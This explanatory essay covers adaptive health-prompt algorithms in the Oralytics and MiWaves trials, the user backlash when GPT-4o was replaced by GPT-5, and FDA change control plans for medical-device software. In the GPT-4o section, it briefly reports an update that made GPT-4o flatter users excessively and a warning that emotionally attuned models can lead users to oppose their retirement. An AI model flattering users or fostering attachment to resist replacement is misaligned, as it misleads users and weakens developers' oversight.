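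Trella and colleagues pooled the data because 140 noisy decisions are too few to learn much about one person. When they replayed the trial in simulation, participants averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing with pooled data and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. The team concludes that pooling was worthwhile, but the gain is only 0.3 seconds. If the simulation is right, separate models would have based each person's prompts on her own behaviour with almost no loss of performance.

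### Limits on the probability of a prompt

The algorithm didn't simply send a prompt whenever the estimated advantage was positive. It calculated a probability and then made a random draw:

P(prompt) = average of ρ(advantage) over the plausible values of β

If ρ were a step that jumps from 0 to 1 where the advantage is zero, this would be the probability that a prompt helps. That probability is unstable when prompts make no difference, because the estimated advantage and its margin of error shrink together as data accumulate. Their ratio keeps varying by chance, so the probability can end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Oralytics instead used a smooth S-shaped curve for ρ. As the margin of error shrinks, the probability then settles near the curve's value at zero, and a small revision to the estimate changes it only slightly.

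*reBandit* (2024) describes a similar algorithm for MiWaves, a trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among young adults. The paper gives replicability as the reason for the smooth curve, since the probabilities might otherwise differ greatly if researchers repeated the study. MiWaves also kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. For Oralytics, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) leaves the limits to the scientific team and uses 0.1 and 0.9 in simulations. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) includes a similar limit in the design of a newer trial.

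Limits on the probability of sending a prompt are meant to make later statistical analysis possible, but they also affect users. Limits of 0.2 and 0.8 make the policy more stable, because no update can change the chance of a prompt by more than 60 percentage points. They also make individual decisions harder to predict, because even a participant who knew the exact probability could correctly predict at most 80% of them on average.

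A limit on the number of prompts may be easier for a user to notice. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial of prompts to interrupt long periods of sitting. The trial's designers wanted an average of 1.5 prompts a day, spread evenly over the times when the system could send one. Meng and colleagues found that the sampling algorithm met both requirements well.

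Oralytics and MiWaves also had minimum and maximum numbers of prompts. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither trial detected a breach of these limits or of the limits on probability. The evidence is stronger for MiWaves, where software checked for breaches, than for Oralytics, where staff checked by hand.

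Participants' prompts also changed for reasons unrelated to learning. The Oralytics algorithm went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones used the last schedule they had received. Early in the trial, a fault in another part of the system sent some participants blank schedules. In MiWaves, one participant got the decision meant for another after staff removed some fraudulent accounts without updating the algorithm's list. Like the users of the Electric Elves, participants could not have told a fault from a new estimate, but in these trials the researchers could, using their logs.

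### Real learning and chance

To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella, Zhang and colleagues used a resampling test that *Did we personalize?* (2023) had applied to HeartSteps. They chose 16 situations and, for each, simulated the trial 500 times on the assumption that prompts had no effect in that situation. If the estimates from the real trial looked like those from the simulations, the apparent learning was probably due to chance. They highlight three of the situations.

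| Time of day | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened app yesterday | Estimated effect of a prompt | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of the time | no | helps | real learning |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of the time | yes | doesn't help | real learning |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of the time | no | helps | probably chance |

In the third situation, the estimated advantage rose during the trial, which made a prompt more likely, although the data did not justify the change. This deployed system had the same problem as the meeting assistant that stops asking after two silences that happened by chance. The smooth curve softened the effect by making the probability change gradually.

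The trial can't show whether weekly updating improved anyone's brushing, because every participant had the learning algorithm and there was no comparison group with fixed probabilities. Trella, Zhang and colleagues leave the health outcomes to a separate analysis and don't test whether participants noticed the updates.

### Prompts at a fixed time

Oralytics kept revising whether to send a prompt, but throughout the trial it based the timing on the usual brushing times that participants had given beforehand. Trella, Zhang and colleagues say that prompts went out in the hour before those times, whereas Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, say that they went out at the times themselves. Gullapalli and colleagues looked at 1,808 mornings and evenings with both a prompt and some brushing, and found that in 47.6% of them the participant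 had brushed before the prompt arrived. The timing was highly predictable because it was based on participants' own schedules, but nearly half of these prompts came too late to help.

A new trial reverses the design. It sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns the time:

prompt time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

If α is 1 and the system predicts that a participant will brush at 8:00, with an uncertainty of an hour, it schedules the prompt for 7:00. When the uncertainty falls to half an hour, the prompt moves to 7:30. Gullapalli and colleagues tried this rule and several others on data from the first trial. The table shows how often the scheduled time fell within the three or five hours before brushing.

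| Rule for the prompt time | Within 3 hours | Within 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time the participant gave | 42.5% | 52.6% |
| That time, moved earlier by a fixed amount | 46.6% | 63.4% |
| Learned time, moved earlier by a fixed amount | 53.8% | 71.2% |
| Learned time, moved earlier when uncertain | 52.4% | 70.4% |

Learning gives the best results, but moving everyone's prompt about two hours earlier achieves 58% of the best gain in the five-hour column, and a one-hour move achieves 36% in the three-hour column. A designer who wants stable behaviour could get that part of the gain with a single change on the first day.

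Among the first 20 people to complete the new trial, the three-hour figure was 58.8% with learned times, compared with 48.8% for the times they had given. The comparison may slightly favour learned times because prompts went out only at those times, and any brushing a prompt triggered soon afterwards counts as a success. The results are preliminary and measure timing, not healthier teeth or how easily people could anticipate the prompts. In the first trial's data, learned times did worse than fixed ones for a participant with a very irregular routine, much as the Nest worked best for households with regular routines.

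### The replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. This was a switch to a new model rather than online updating, so the case is evidence about how people adapt to a system, not about how a small change in an estimate alters a policy.

OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 for its better software engineering and lower rate of false statements. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users complained that it lacked the rapport they had with GPT-4o and couldn't follow the private language they had developed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that people had learned GPT-4o's quirks, refined their instructions to suit it and built work processes around its output, and said the replacement made that effort worthless. One called the loss of access without notice "a huge blow to business". Comments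 from Japanese and English speakers in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include grief for a lost companion and requests to keep the old model as an option.

OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says that it returned as their default, but a post paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) describes the older models as an option buried in the settings. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that could have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. GPT-4o's return was temporary, and in early 2026 OpenAI announced that access to it through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, would end in February. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

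*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,400 of the movement's posts by theme. Nearly a third concern experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI. A separate theme covers how the company handled the transition, including how much notice it gave, how quickly it retired the model and whether the replacement was ready. Some users evidently objected to how the change was made as well as to the new model.

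The posts can't show how many users felt this way. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the switch had no reason to join a campaign for GPT-4o, and one campaigner can write hundreds of posts. About 11% of the posts are about the campaign itself, including its petitions.

It is also hard to tell what people were reacting to, because the tone, the abilities and the choice of models all changed at about the same time, and many users had no warning. People may also complain about an update for reasons other than lost habits. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it after criticism. Users would presumably have disliked the flattery even with a month's notice.

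Users' attachment to an old model is weak evidence that it served them better. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A company could learn more by moving users to a new model on randomly chosen dates, giving only some of them notice, and comparing how their work went before and after. This would separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the new model.

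### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators help decide when the software in medical devices may change. The simplest arrangement is a locked algorithm, which gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. In the United States, manufacturers have generally had to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant modification, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. This helps keep what doctors know about a device accurate, but it also delays corrections, and a locked algorithm can become outdated, as the brushing times did in the first Oralytics trial.

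The FDA allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the changes it covers need no further submission. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A change outside the plan can still require a new submission.

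The FDA published a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* describes the final version as largely consistent with the draft. The FDA issued the latest version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that such guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities.

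Such a plan resembles the registered protocol for Oralytics, which fixed the learning method but let the weights change. It differs from a formal constraint because its assurance comes from tests and review rather than a proof about every possible action.

A plan that sets only a minimum detection rate for a hospital's sepsis alarm could still permit updates that conflict with what nurses have learned about the alarm. A compatibility limit would help, such as allowing each update to miss at most 2 of the patients whom the previous version detected. But if the first version detected 90 of 100 patients in a test, ten such updates could miss 20 of those 90, so the plan would also need a limit measured against the version that the FDA first reviewed.

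Nurses' habits change too, and after a few years most will know only the recent versions. They need to hear about each update when it arrives. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers labelling. The manufacturer can use the label to describe what has changed, but a nurse on a night shift may never see it.
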